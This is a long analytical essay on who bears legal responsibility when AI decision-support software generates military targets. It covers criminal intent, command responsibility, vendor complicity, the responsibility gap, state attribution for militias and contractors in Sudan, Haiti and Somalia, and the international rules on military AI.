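A person is reckless if they see a serious risk and take it without good reason. *Dolus eventualis*, a similar idea from continental European law, means foreseeing a harmful result and accepting it. The International Criminal Court declined to extend liability that far in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

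The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, holding that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", which leaves some room for argument. But the Rome Statute's definition of the crime uses the word "intentionally", which favours the strict reading.

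Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argued for the lower standard, recklessness, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). She thought it would better capture the guilt of a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. Recklessness covers only unjustified risks, which answers the objection armies might raise that soldiers take risks all the time. A 10% chance of killing a civilian is easier to justify when the target is a rocket crew about to fire than when it is a low-ranking member asleep at home.

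Bo concluded that even this standard would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because the software changes what people perceive and so whether they are aware of a risk. The analyst in the pharmacist's case, for example, may not have seen a risk to accept if nobody told him the error rate. Lowering the standard would make him responsible only if he had read the test report or noticed other names on the list that made no sense.

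An officer who notices the shop sign while the aircraft is on its way and doesn't call off the strike might instead be charged for failing to act. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that this charge is also uncertain, because treating a failure to act as committing the crime seems to work only for crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks partly by the death or serious injury they cause, whereas the Rome Statute defines them by the act of attacking. The outcome could therefore depend on which court hears the case and whether its law treats omissions like acts.

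A military court can also punish negligence through a charge such as dereliction of duty. The penalty is usually much lighter than for a war crime, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the analyst knew the target was a civilian.

### The commander and the general above him

The commander ordered the strike, so a prosecutor could charge him with ordering a crime, and Article 30 would apply to him too. He probably knows different things from the analyst, who has seen the pharmacist's file but may never have heard how often the software is wrong. The commander may have seen the error rate in a briefing without ever seeing the file. Under criminal law, a court would assess each person's knowledge separately, even though together they know enough to doubt the target.

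Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps (Public.Law). This could matter for a general who approved the software and never asked how accurate it was. A defence minister has more protection, because a civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

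Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst and the commander both made honest mistakes, their general failed to prevent a wrongful death, but he isn't liable under Article 28 because there was no war crime. Rethinking SLIC describes a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which can't have the guilty mind that the underlying crime requires. The prosecution faces the same problem with a person who simply believed the software's output.

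If a court accepts recklessness and finds that the analyst was reckless, the prosecution must then show that the general should have known about it. Jenks and Roff (2022) explain that under this standard, commanders are expected to stay aware of what their subordinates are doing so they can spot signs of coming violations. They argue that the standard will have to change because of AI-enabled systems. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns against assuming that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities "should have known" what it would do. It says the leading authority supports the opposite conclusion, and that a fast system may cause harm before the commander has any warning.

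An error rate alone is weak evidence against the general. He can learn from it that one name in ten is wrong, but not that his analysts are approving names they have reason to doubt. Repeated reports that shopkeepers and teachers on the same list had been killed would be much better evidence, as would a log showing that analysts approve a name every 20 seconds. A general who received either would find it hard to defend doing nothing, when he could raise the threshold, check another sample or demand a second source for each name.

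*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, holds that a responsible commander must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use. By that standard, a general who never asked for the software's error rate has already done something morally wrong, regardless of what a court could prove.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt existing law by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would answer for the software as they do for soldiers. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also answer for it, because in some cases they would count as commanders too. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this approach to strict liability, which requires no guilty mind.

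The proposal would allow someone to be held responsible when the analyst is innocent, but only if Article 28 is read very broadly. Bo cites Alessandra Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, an article whose title is the obvious objection. Article 28 requires a commander to prevent crimes or refer them for prosecution, and nobody can prosecute a program. It also requires effective command and control, which a procurement officer who signed a contract two years earlier doesn't have.

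In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes a presumption that would shift the burden of evidence to superiors, who are better placed than prosecutors to explain what an opaque system did. This is a sensible answer to the practical problem, but Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants against any reversal of the burden of proof. The ICC therefore probably couldn't adopt the presumption without changing its treaty. A disciplinary board or a civil court would have more freedom to adopt one.

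### The vendor that set the threshold

The ICC tries people, not companies, so a prosecutor would have to charge an engineer or an executive. The obvious charge is complicity, which means helping someone else commit a crime. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable on that basis under the Rome Statute.

The engineer who set the threshold can't be complicit unless there was a crime, which is also the first obstacle to prosecuting the general. The second obstacle is intent. The statute's main provision on assistance covers people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, but the engineer wanted to satisfy a customer. Another provision covers people who contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends, but this army didn't intend to kill civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal was less demanding and generally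 asked whether helpers knew they were assisting a crime.

The threshold is still the best evidence against the vendor, because the engineer may well have tested it. Suppose her tests showed that most of the extra names would be wrong. If she warned the army and it went ahead, both she and the officers knew the risk, which strengthens the case against the officers. If she hid the results, the officers have a better defence and the company has misled its customer. Either way, a prosecutor needs the test report and the messages about it.

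The prosecutor must also show that lowering the threshold caused this particular death. If the engineer lowered it from 8 to 7 and the pharmacist scored 9 out of 10, the software would have listed him even without her change. If he scored 7.5, her change put him on the list. Some systems may be so opaque that a court can't apply its tests of causation, according to *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025).

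Vendors say their customers are responsible. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that responsibility "always remains with the military organization", according to IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. The armed forces do make the final decision, but that doesn't rule out vendor responsibility, because an accomplice by definition leaves the final act to someone else. Ibtihal Aboussad, a former Microsoft employee, alleges that Palantir's systems shield Israel from legal accountability. Akcan, Oran and Karahacioglu (2026), in *Palantir AI technologies used in Israeli attacks, say reports*, quote her and also report that Palantir denied a human rights group's claim that Israel directly used its technology in attacks on Gaza.

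A vendor's conduct after the sale also matters, because a company that keeps adjusting a targeting model during a war is likely to learn how it performs and would find it harder to plead ignorance than one that delivered a product it could no longer access. In March 2026 the Pentagon told a court that AI developers keep "privileged access" to their deployed models because the models need constant tuning. Anthropic disputed that it could alter a model after deployment. Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, considers both sides complicit in war crimes in Iran, which is her opinion and not a court's finding.

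In an American civil suit, the army's request would help the vendor. The Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. An engineer who set the threshold the army asked for and reported her test results would fit that description fairly well.

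### The responsibility gap

Philosophers described a broader version of this problem before any army used machine learning to build target lists. Andreas Matthias named it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it (Matthias).
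2. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can fully foresee or control what it does (Matthias).
3. The machine can't take the blame, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it (Sparrow).
4. For some of the deaths such a machine causes, there is therefore nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.
5. A just war requires that somebody can answer for each death (Sparrow).

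Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He thought it unfair to blame either the programmer or the commanding officer for a choice the machine made by itself. Human Rights Watch reached a similar position on legal grounds in 2015. It found no plausible way to close the gap in accountability and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute.

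Later writers extended the argument to software that only advises. Jain's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021) describes the same gap when a person relies on an algorithm, because nobody then has the guilty mind the crime requires. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists the gap among the unresolved debates about decision support.

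The second premise is only partly true of the pharmacist. Nobody could have foreseen that the software would name him, but its developers could have measured roughly how many people like him it would name. This casts doubt on the first premise. People blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though he doesn't know which child will step out, because he knows the kind of harm he is risking. If knowingly taking such a risk is enough for moral responsibility, the army that lowered the threshold is morally responsible for the pharmacist's death.

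Article 30, however, is close to Matthias's first premise. On the strict reading, it requires near certainty about the result, and a known risk isn't enough. The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of international criminal law than of morality.

### Does the gap remain when a person approved?

The simplest reply to the argument is that people chose to deploy the system. This reply works better for decision support than for autonomous weapons. Bo cites another lawyer, Paola Gaeta, who doubts whether an attack caused by an autonomous system's failure counts as the user's act. With decision support, the commander clearly attacked the pharmacist, since he ordered a strike on a named man at a known address. But even when a person approves the target and is therefore the one who acted, a court must still decide whether that person had a guilty mind.

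Approval can also put the blame in the wrong place. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents which found that pilots were still blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An army could similarly blame the analyst, who had 20 seconds to check the target and did not know the system's error rate, when his superiors had set the pace and chosen the threshold. He did fail to verify the target, but their decisions made such failures likely.

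States are responsible for their armies' breaches whatever any individual intended, and this applies equally to both kinds of system. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, according to Public.Law, does not affect the responsibility of states. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof builds on this by proposing "war torts", which would make states liable for harm from autonomous weapons without proof of a soldier's guilt. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes a related mechanism for attributing accountability to people when no individual's fault can be established.

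State responsibility could give the pharmacist's family compensation and an apology, and it doesn't depend on whether the error came from a person or a program. But it won't punish anyone, and the general who never asked about the error rate could keep his post. Sparrow wanted a person to answer for each death, so state responsibility meets his demand only if an institution can take that person's place.

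Kevin Jon Heller, who analysed signature strikes, replies that human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which nobody is criminally liable. He thinks autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen this existing gap in liability, and he doubts they will, because he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

After American forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, the Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the errors were unintentional.

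Bo accepts that the gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. It persists partly because the law concentrates on intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue cases of unintended harm. She draws on Hathaway and Khan, who describe how each person in a targeting process can blame another. A targeting specialist can blame the commander for pressing for a low casualty estimate, the commander can blame the intelligence, and both can also blame the software. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, told Arab News that people are still responsible for mistakes when they use AI, but that AI makes them feel less responsible and so more willing to use force.

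Heller's own test may also be harder to pass than he suggests. In the earlier example, the army with the more accurate software hit 25 wrong targets instead of 10 because it carried out more strikes. If all of those hits were honest mistakes, the gap would have grown.

For decision-support software, much of the gap in legal responsibility comes from choices about law and enforcement. Governments could punish recklessness, require armies to record what each reviewer saw, and pay families without waiting for a conviction. Even with these reforms, no individual would deserve punishment if everyone took proper care, tested the software and checked the file, and a pharmacist still looked exactly like a fighter. The same was true when analysts compiled target lists by hand.

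### Cases so far

In May 2025, Bo found that no one had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting. Between then and November 2026, no prosecution, disciplinary case or victim's civil suit centered on an AI-generated target appears to have become public. The lack of public cases is stronger evidence that there were no trials than that no one was disciplined, because armies rarely announce reprimands.

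French judges are investigating a 2024 Israeli strike on a residential building in Beirut. The artist Ali Cherri, whose parents died in the strike, filed the complaint, according to *French judges probe war crimes complaint against Israeli army in Lebanon* (2026). That report doesn't mention software, but an investigating judge could ask how the building came to be a target.

The ICC has had a warrant out for Yoav Gallant, Israel's former defence minister, since November 2024. In November 2026 a Belgian legal group, the Hind Rajab Foundation, asked the US Justice Department to prosecute him. According to Arab News' *Human rights group seeks US prosecution of Yoav Gallant for war crimes*, the request concerns his policies, his public statements and the military operations he oversaw, including the siege of Gaza. Such a case doesn't need to establish who or what picked an individual target.

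Anthropic is suing the Pentagon to challenge the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The lawsuit is about AI in war, but no victim is a party to it. A judge in California granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and an appeals court in Washington refused its request for an emergency stay in April.

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. His family might therefore seem to have the best chance of bringing a test case, but their lawyer would have to prove that software found this particular target, and it isn't known whether it did.

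## Why is responsibility harder to fix when the force is not a regular army?

When an army bombs the wrong house, its state is responsible because soldiers are part of the state. If a militia or a contractor drops the bomb, the victim's family first has to show that the act belongs to a state. Lawyers call this step attribution, and it is the main difficulty in claims against the foreign backers of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Attribution is easier in Haiti, where the harder question is which body of law the task force must follow. In Puntland, nobody has proved whose drone it was.

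### When a state answers for a force

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out rules for state responsibility in articles that courts largely treat as customary law. Article 4 covers state organs, such as an army, a police force or a spy agency. A state is responsible for its organs at every level of the hierarchy, so a government can't escape responsibility by putting a unit outside the police. Article 5 covers bodies that aren't part of the state but have public powers under its law, such as a company that runs a prison. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

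When a pilot disobeys orders, the kind of force he belongs to affects whether the state is responsible. If he belongs to a state organ or a body with public powers, Article 7 makes the state responsible anyway. Article 7 doesn't mention groups that fall only under Article 8, so a state can argue that a militia that exceeded its instructions was acting on its own behalf.

The RSF was part of the Sudanese state until April 2023, and Sudan answers for what the RSF did before then. Sudan doesn't normally answer for what the RSF has since done as a rebel force. That would change if the RSF won, because under Article 10 the acts of a movement that becomes the new government count as the state's own.

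### Two tests of control

In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but for the contras' acts only in certain instances where Americans had taken part and given directions. The contras' general dependence on American help was not enough. Under this "effective control" test, a state is responsible for an armed group's violation only if it controlled the particular operation in which the violation happened.

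The judgment bears directly on target generation because the court included selecting the contras' targets among the kinds of support that were insufficient by themselves, even if decisive.

In 1999, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ruling in the case of the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, required only "overall control" for an organised armed group. Beyond financing and equipping the group, the state must take part in planning and supervising its military operations, but it need not control each one.

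The International Law Commission plays down the conflict between the two rulings because the tribunal was trying individuals and deciding which rules of war applied in Bosnia, not whether a state was responsible. The ICJ kept its own test, effective control, when it ruled on the genocide at Srebrenica in 2007. Two scholars, Jörn Griebel and Milan Plücken, accuse the court of serious errors of method, and *State Responsibility for Acts of Non State Actors* replies to them. Despite the criticism, effective control is still the test more likely to decide a claim between states.

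The table applies both tests to the help a state might give a militia.

| What the state does | Effective control? | Overall control? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies drones and money | No | No |
| Pays for operators who take orders from the militia | No | Not by itself |
| Supplies a list of possible targets | No | Not by itself, though it may count as help with planning |
| Regularly helps plan and supervise operations | Not by itself | Yes |
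| Orders a strike on a particular target | Yes, for that strike | Yes, at least for that strike |

If the state's own soldiers fly the drones, neither test is needed, because Article 4 already covers them.

Suppose a state runs target-generating software and sends a militia 200 proposed targets a day, and a militia commander picks which ones to attack. Under the ICJ's approach, the strikes would probably not count as the state's because the commander chose them, even if he approved all 200 without reading them. If the state ordered a strike, however, it could be responsible, because Article 8 lists instructions separately from control. Responsibility could therefore depend on whether the state told the militia to attack a building or only pointed it out.

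### The RSF's suppliers and hired pilots

Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (2026) applies both tests to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and finds no evidence that the UAE controls the RSF. The harder case is Global Security Services Group (GSSG), an Abu Dhabi company that appears to have hired the Colombians who flew RSF drones.

GSSG holds a rare licence for armed guards and has called itself the UAE government's only armed private security provider. Its recruits passed through at least two apparent Emirati military sites. One recruit said that nobody stamped his group's passports when they landed and that a bus took them straight to a base. Sudan Tribune (2026) cites testimony to the UN fact-finding mission that some contractors trained for two months alongside RSF fighters at a military-style site in the UAE.

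Human Rights Watch concludes that overall control of the company is plausible, but effective control would need more evidence. This seems right, because a licence and influential friends show that a company is close to a government, but not that it takes orders from it. The use of military bases is better evidence, because someone in the armed forces must have let the recruits in.

A confidential report by a UN panel of experts has since found "conclusively" that GSSG hired the men, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Backed Colombian Mercenaries Fighting in Sudan, UN Finds*. The UAE replied that it had investigated the company and given the panel its findings. AP's *UAE accused of training Colombian mercenaries for Sudan's war* (2026) reported that the UAE has also said any private supporter of an armed group would be acting "without state authorization" and would face prosecution. Lack of authorization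 would be a good defence under Article 8, but a poor one if Emirati law had given the company public powers and it was using them, because Article 7 applies even when the state did not authorize the conduct.

Even a successful claim about GSSG might establish only that the UAE supplied pilots. To attribute a particular strike, a lawyer would have to show who gave the pilot his orders that day. If an RSF commander gave them, the strike is attributable to the RSF.

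Under Article 16, a state can also be responsible for knowingly aiding a wrongful act. Human Rights Watch relies on this article, but only by analogy, since the text refers to aid to "another State" and the RSF isn't one. According to a United Nations commentary, a state that aids a wrongful act is responsible only to the extent of its aid, whereas one that directs and controls the act is responsible for all of it.

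The Nicaragua judgment suggests a firmer basis for responsibility, because the court held the United States responsible for its own support without attributing most of the contras' conduct to it. Mohamed Chande Othman, who chairs the UN mission, told the Human Rights Council in September that states must take reasonable steps to prevent violations where the risk is clear and foreseeable (UN Geneva, *HRC63*, 2026). In the mission's view, this includes stopping mercenary and supply networks that operate from or through a state's territory, as reported in Global Issues' *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new report finds* (2026).

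Those duties don't depend on who controls the RSF. The UAE would have to explain what it knew about the recruits at its bases and what it did about them. It could hardly claim it didn't know, because Emirati law requires private security companies to coordinate their activities with the authorities.

### Haiti: policing or armed conflict?

Haiti's task force answers to the prime minister, which makes it a state organ. A contractor's pilot who flies for it would probably fall under Article 5 or Article 8. The government therefore can't easily disown a strike by saying that a foreigner was at the controls.

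Whether the strike was lawful depends first on whether Haiti is in an armed conflict. The law of war applies to fighting inside a country only if the violence is intense enough and the armed group is organised enough to count as a party. Criminal gangs can qualify because a group's motive doesn't matter. The government's label for the fighting isn't decisive either.

Haiti probably meets the first condition. Security forces killed 1,149 people in the first three months of 2026, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. The second is more doubtful. Many gangs around the capital belong to a coalition called Viv Ansanm, which has carried out coordinated attacks, but its leaders may not be able to make all the member gangs obey orders.

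On the public evidence, the law-enforcement standard is the right one for now. It is the default, and a government that wants a wider power to kill should have to show that both conditions are met. According to JURIST, Human Rights Watch takes the same approach and calls the strikes extrajudicial killings that breach customary law and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A lawyer could still reasonably argue that the coalition is a party to an armed conflict, which would change who may lawfully be killed.

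| Person | Law enforcement | Law of war |
|---|---|---|
| A gunman firing at residents | Yes, if nothing less would protect them | Yes |
| An armed member asleep at home | No | Yes, if fighting is his regular role |
| A leader handing out gifts at a party | No | Yes, if he directs the fighting and the expected civilian deaths aren't excessive |
| A member who only collects extortion money | No | No |
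| A child standing near the leader | No | Not as a target, though a lawful attack on the leader may kill the child |

The third and fifth rows resemble a real case, the September 2025 strike on a gang leader's party. A drone exploded outside a recreational complex where he was giving presents to children. According to Common Dreams, Human Rights Watch counted ten people outside the gangs killed, nine of them children. Under the law-enforcement standard, the attack was unlawful unless the leader posed an imminent threat to someone's life that nothing else could stop. Under the law of war, lawyers would have to ask how many children the operators expected to kill and whether they could have waited until he left. The attack might well fail that test too, but its legality would be more open to argument.

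The choice of law also affects the 1,183 people whom Human Rights Watch's figures leave in the gang category. Even if they all belonged to gangs, membership alone would not make killing them lawful policing.

The rule for Haiti's foreign helpers is simpler than the rule for the RSF's, because Haiti is a state and Article 16 covers help given to states. The American export licence for Vectus, the contractor, doesn't make its strikes American acts, since permission isn't an instruction. But the Pentagon now plans to "formalize" coordination between Vectus, the task force and the UN-backed Gang Suppression Force. If the Pentagon shares intelligence for strikes it knows to be unlawful, the United States could be responsible for that help. The International Law Commission's commentary sets a strict test, under which the helper must have been aware of the wrongful conduct and intended to facilitate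 it.

### A strike that no state claims

If the Emirati air force bombed the two men near Togga Gaaca, attribution is simple, because an air force is a state organ. But a family with a fragment of tail fin has to prove that it was the Emirati air force. Under Article 11, a state can take responsibility for conduct by acknowledging and adopting it, but it can avoid doing so by staying silent.

According to A News, US Africa Command's last declared strike on Islamic State in the region was on 6 May. The command's denial covers only its own forces on 10 November, not whether Americans supplied the target. If they did, holding the United States responsible under Article 16 would require proof that the strike was wrongful and that the Americans knew the circumstances. Article 16 would be hard to apply if they passed on the location of a man they believed to be a fighter.

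Somalia could have a claim of its own. A state's valid consent can keep a foreign strike on its territory from violating its sovereignty, but earlier in 2026 Somalia cancelled its agreements with the UAE and closed its airspace to Emirati military aircraft. An Emirati strike in November would therefore probably have breached Somali sovereignty, whoever it killed.

Somalia may also be responsible. Members of Puntland's maritime police help coordinate the strikes, and Article 4 includes the organs of a state's regions, so the federal government could be legally responsible for their actions even though it doesn't control Puntland. Responding to the UN mission's report on Sudan, the government said there had been "gaps" in information-sharing with the regions, according to Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes*.

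### Secrecy and hired foreigners

American law defines covert action as activity abroad in which the government intends its role not to be apparent or acknowledged. The president must approve it in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress. Some legislators may therefore know who carried out a strike but not be free to tell the victims. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it held any records on drone strikes, because officials had already discussed the subject in public. The ruling didn't require the agency to release any records. The UAE has even less outside scrutiny, with few if any checks on its president's security apparatus, according to Human Rights Watch.

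A contractor's home country may have no court that can try him. According to Common Dreams, a State Department official told Reuters that Americans working for Vectus did not have to disclose their activities because their client, Haiti, was a foreign government. The official also said that Washington had no oversight of the company's operations. The main American law for prosecuting contractors abroad covers people who work for the US government in support of the Pentagon's mission, so it does not apply to contractors employed by Haiti.

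The War Crimes Act applies to Americans anywhere, but only for crimes linked to an armed conflict. If Haiti's campaign is law enforcement rather than armed conflict, fewer of the killings are lawful, but American prosecutors cannot use the Act.

Even when courts have jurisdiction, the result may not last. In 2014, American courts convicted four guards from Blackwater, Erik Prince's earlier company, over a 2007 massacre in Baghdad. President Trump pardoned them near the end of his first term.

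Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross launched the Montreux Document in 2008 to clarify such cases. It restates the existing duties of the states that hire military contractors, the states where the contractors work and the states where their companies are based, and adds recommendations on vetting, licensing and rules for the use of force. The United States was among the first 17 governments to support it. But the text is explicitly non-binding, so a victim's family can't sue over a breach of it. It is also written for cases where the client is a state, and has no category for a militia that uses contractors.

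Armed groups have fewer procedural duties than states. Additional Protocol I requires its member states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) has no equivalent treaty duty, so outsiders can't demand such a review from it. No treaty requires the RSF to disclose its strikes or investigate them in a set way either.

The rules on who may be attacked bind the RSF. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions applies to "each Party to the conflict", and customary law requires armed groups to verify targets. The UN mission found that RSF drone attacks in El Obeid and elsewhere had violated these customary rules, according to JURIST's *UN Fact-Finding Mission warns foreign support is fueling Sudan's war* (2026). Courts can try the group's members for war crimes and its leaders under command responsibility, which also covers people who act as military commanders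 without formal rank.

GSSG's managers may be easier to prosecute than the engineer who set a threshold for an army. The army was trying to hit fighters, so there may have been no crime for her to assist. But the RSF's crimes were deliberate, and they were widely reported before many of the Colombians arrived. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the managers knew and, for some forms of complicity, that they meant to help.

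### Which routes have produced results

The table lists what each route had produced by November 2026. The periods start from different events, so they aren't a ranking.

| Route | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions | Listed an RSF procurement chief and three Colombians | 17 months after the first public evidence of Colombian fighters |
| UN fact-finding mission | Found serious violations by both sides' drones and traced the RSF's supply network | Nearly three years after its creation |
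| International Criminal Court (ICC) | Convicted one Janjaweed leader | 20 years after the Security Council's referral |
| ICJ | Dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE | Two months |
| Arms-transfer rules | Exposed diverted weapons | Five months in the quickest case |
| US Congress | Questioned officials about Vectus | More than a year after the Haitian strikes began |

The Security Council's sanctions committee imposed sanctions on 28 April 2026. Reuters' *UN sanctions brother of Sudan's RSF leader, Colombian mercenaries* (2026) lists Algoney Hamdan Dagalo, the RSF leader's brother, and three Colombians accused of recruiting, though a summary on allAfrica counts two people linked to the recruitment. The men deployed included drone pilots, according to the UN's reasons for listing one recruiter, Alvaro Andres Quijano Becerra, as given in a Council of the EU document (2026).

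Sanctions can freeze assets and restrict travel without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof, which helps explain why they came sooner than a trial. But this round came six months after El Fasher fell and named neither GSSG nor any Emirati. Networks can also adapt to scrutiny. Sudan Tribune reported that the US Treasury, which imposed its own further sanctions that month, found that the recruiters had set up a front company in February 2025 after earlier firms drew attention.

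The Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Sudan in October 2023, according to Al-Monitor's *UN's Sudan probe says foreign fighters fuelling conflict* (2026). The mission's report on drones and foreign support came out in September 2026. The mission can't punish anyone, and neither the army nor the RSF has cooperated, as Daily Sabah's *UN slams foreign networks for helping fuel Sudan's brutal war* notes. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's. Still, its account of who supplied and operated the RSF's drones could give a prosecutor a starting point.

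In October 2025 the ICC convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Janjaweed leader also known as Ali Kushayb, of 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. Judges later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Much of the delay between the crimes and the conviction came from getting him to court, since the ICC issued a warrant in 2007 and he surrendered only in 2020. Survivors could testify that they had seen him or heard him give orders. People hit by a drone from an airfield 150 miles away can't identify who chose them as targets, so prosecutors would need communications records or a witness from inside the force.

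The ICC's mandate in Sudan is limited to Darfur, which covers El Fasher but not the RSF's strikes on El Obeid in North Kordofan. In OHCHR's *Sudan*, the UN mission asked for the mandate to be extended to the whole country and for a new independent court to work alongside the ICC. The ICC may already have jurisdiction over any Colombian pilots, because Colombia is a member state and the court's jurisdiction covers members' nationals wherever they act, but Sudan, Haiti, Somalia and the UAE are not members.

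Sudan sued the UAE at the ICJ in March 2025, alleging complicity in genocide. The court removed the case from its list in May without considering the question of control, because the UAE had not accepted its jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention.

Arms rules have exposed suppliers more often than they have stopped them. Human Rights Watch describes three types of equipment that ended up with the RSF after manufacturers sold them to the Emirati military on condition that it not pass them on. Fighters captured one type, Bulgarian mortar rounds, in November 2024, and by the following April the broadcaster France 24 had traced them to an Emirati purchase. Nobody has established the full chain of custody for any of the three, and some of the equipment may have reached the RSF while the force was still part of the Sudanese state.

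The Arms Trade Treaty forbids member states from approving an arms export if they know the weapons would be used for war crimes. An exporter who sold to the UAE can reply that it didn't know the weapons would go to Sudan. The treaty also doesn't cover ordinary commercial quadcopters, which the RSF turns into weapons itself.

The UN embargo is simpler, because it bans supplying weapons to the warring parties in Darfur. Delivering drones to the RSF's airfield at Nyala, in Darfur, breaches it even if the drones are later used to attack El Obeid. The ban has existed since 2004, but enforcement is missing. A resolution the United States drafted in August 2026 would demand that all countries stop supporting either side, and it specifically deplores launching drones from third countries.

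At the House hearing on Vectus, an official said that its operations with the Haitian task force had become "more and more discriminant". Casualty figures cited by Common Dreams give some reason to doubt that. Human Rights Watch counted 109 people outside the gangs killed or injured in drone strikes between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, or about ten a month. The UN counted at least 69 from January to March 2026, or 23 a month. The two organisations may count differently, and the average strike could still have harmed fewer bystanders if the number of strikes rose faster than the casualties. Joaquin Castro, the Democratic congressman who questioned the officials, promised further oversight, but the hearing gave him no power to stop the strikes.

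## Which rules cover target-generating software, and where do they stop?

No treaty deals specifically with software that recommends targets to a person. The law of war governs the strike that follows, and it binds both armies and militias. But most newer rules on military AI either concern autonomous weapons or have no legal force, and few apply to paramilitary forces.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover software that only recommends? | Does it reach paramilitary use? |
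|---|---|---|---|
| Planned instrument on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Probably not | Only in armed conflict, and only if it becomes binding |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | Those on military AI do | They mention it as a risk |
| REAIM summit declarations | Nobody | Yes | No |
| Weapons reviews under Article 36 | More than 170 states | Disputed | Only for forces that belong to a state |
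| EU AI Act | Companies and authorities in the EU | Not if the use is purely military | Yes, for policing |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon | No |
| British defence AI policy | The Ministry of Defence | Yes | No |
| Suppliers' terms | The customer | If the contract says so | Only if the force is a customer |

### What the Geneva conference decided

The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons hold a review conference every five years. At the latest one, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, they gave their expert group two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

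Campaigners had asked for more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC wanted a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably and on those that target people. Austria, one of the governments keenest on new rules, argued that without a common text each country would interpret the law in its own way.

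Russia led the opposition, according to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, and diplomats accused it of obstructing the talks. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had justified its position by saying that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how people control them.

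Existing law applies, as Russia says, but the duty to verify a target doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on it or what evidence they must see. If each state decides this for itself, an army can treat a 20-second review as enough.

Before the conference, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States and Israel were also set to oppose binding rules. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. It got a shorter timetable than it wanted but avoided any commitment to a treaty. The diplomats who criticised Russia said the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

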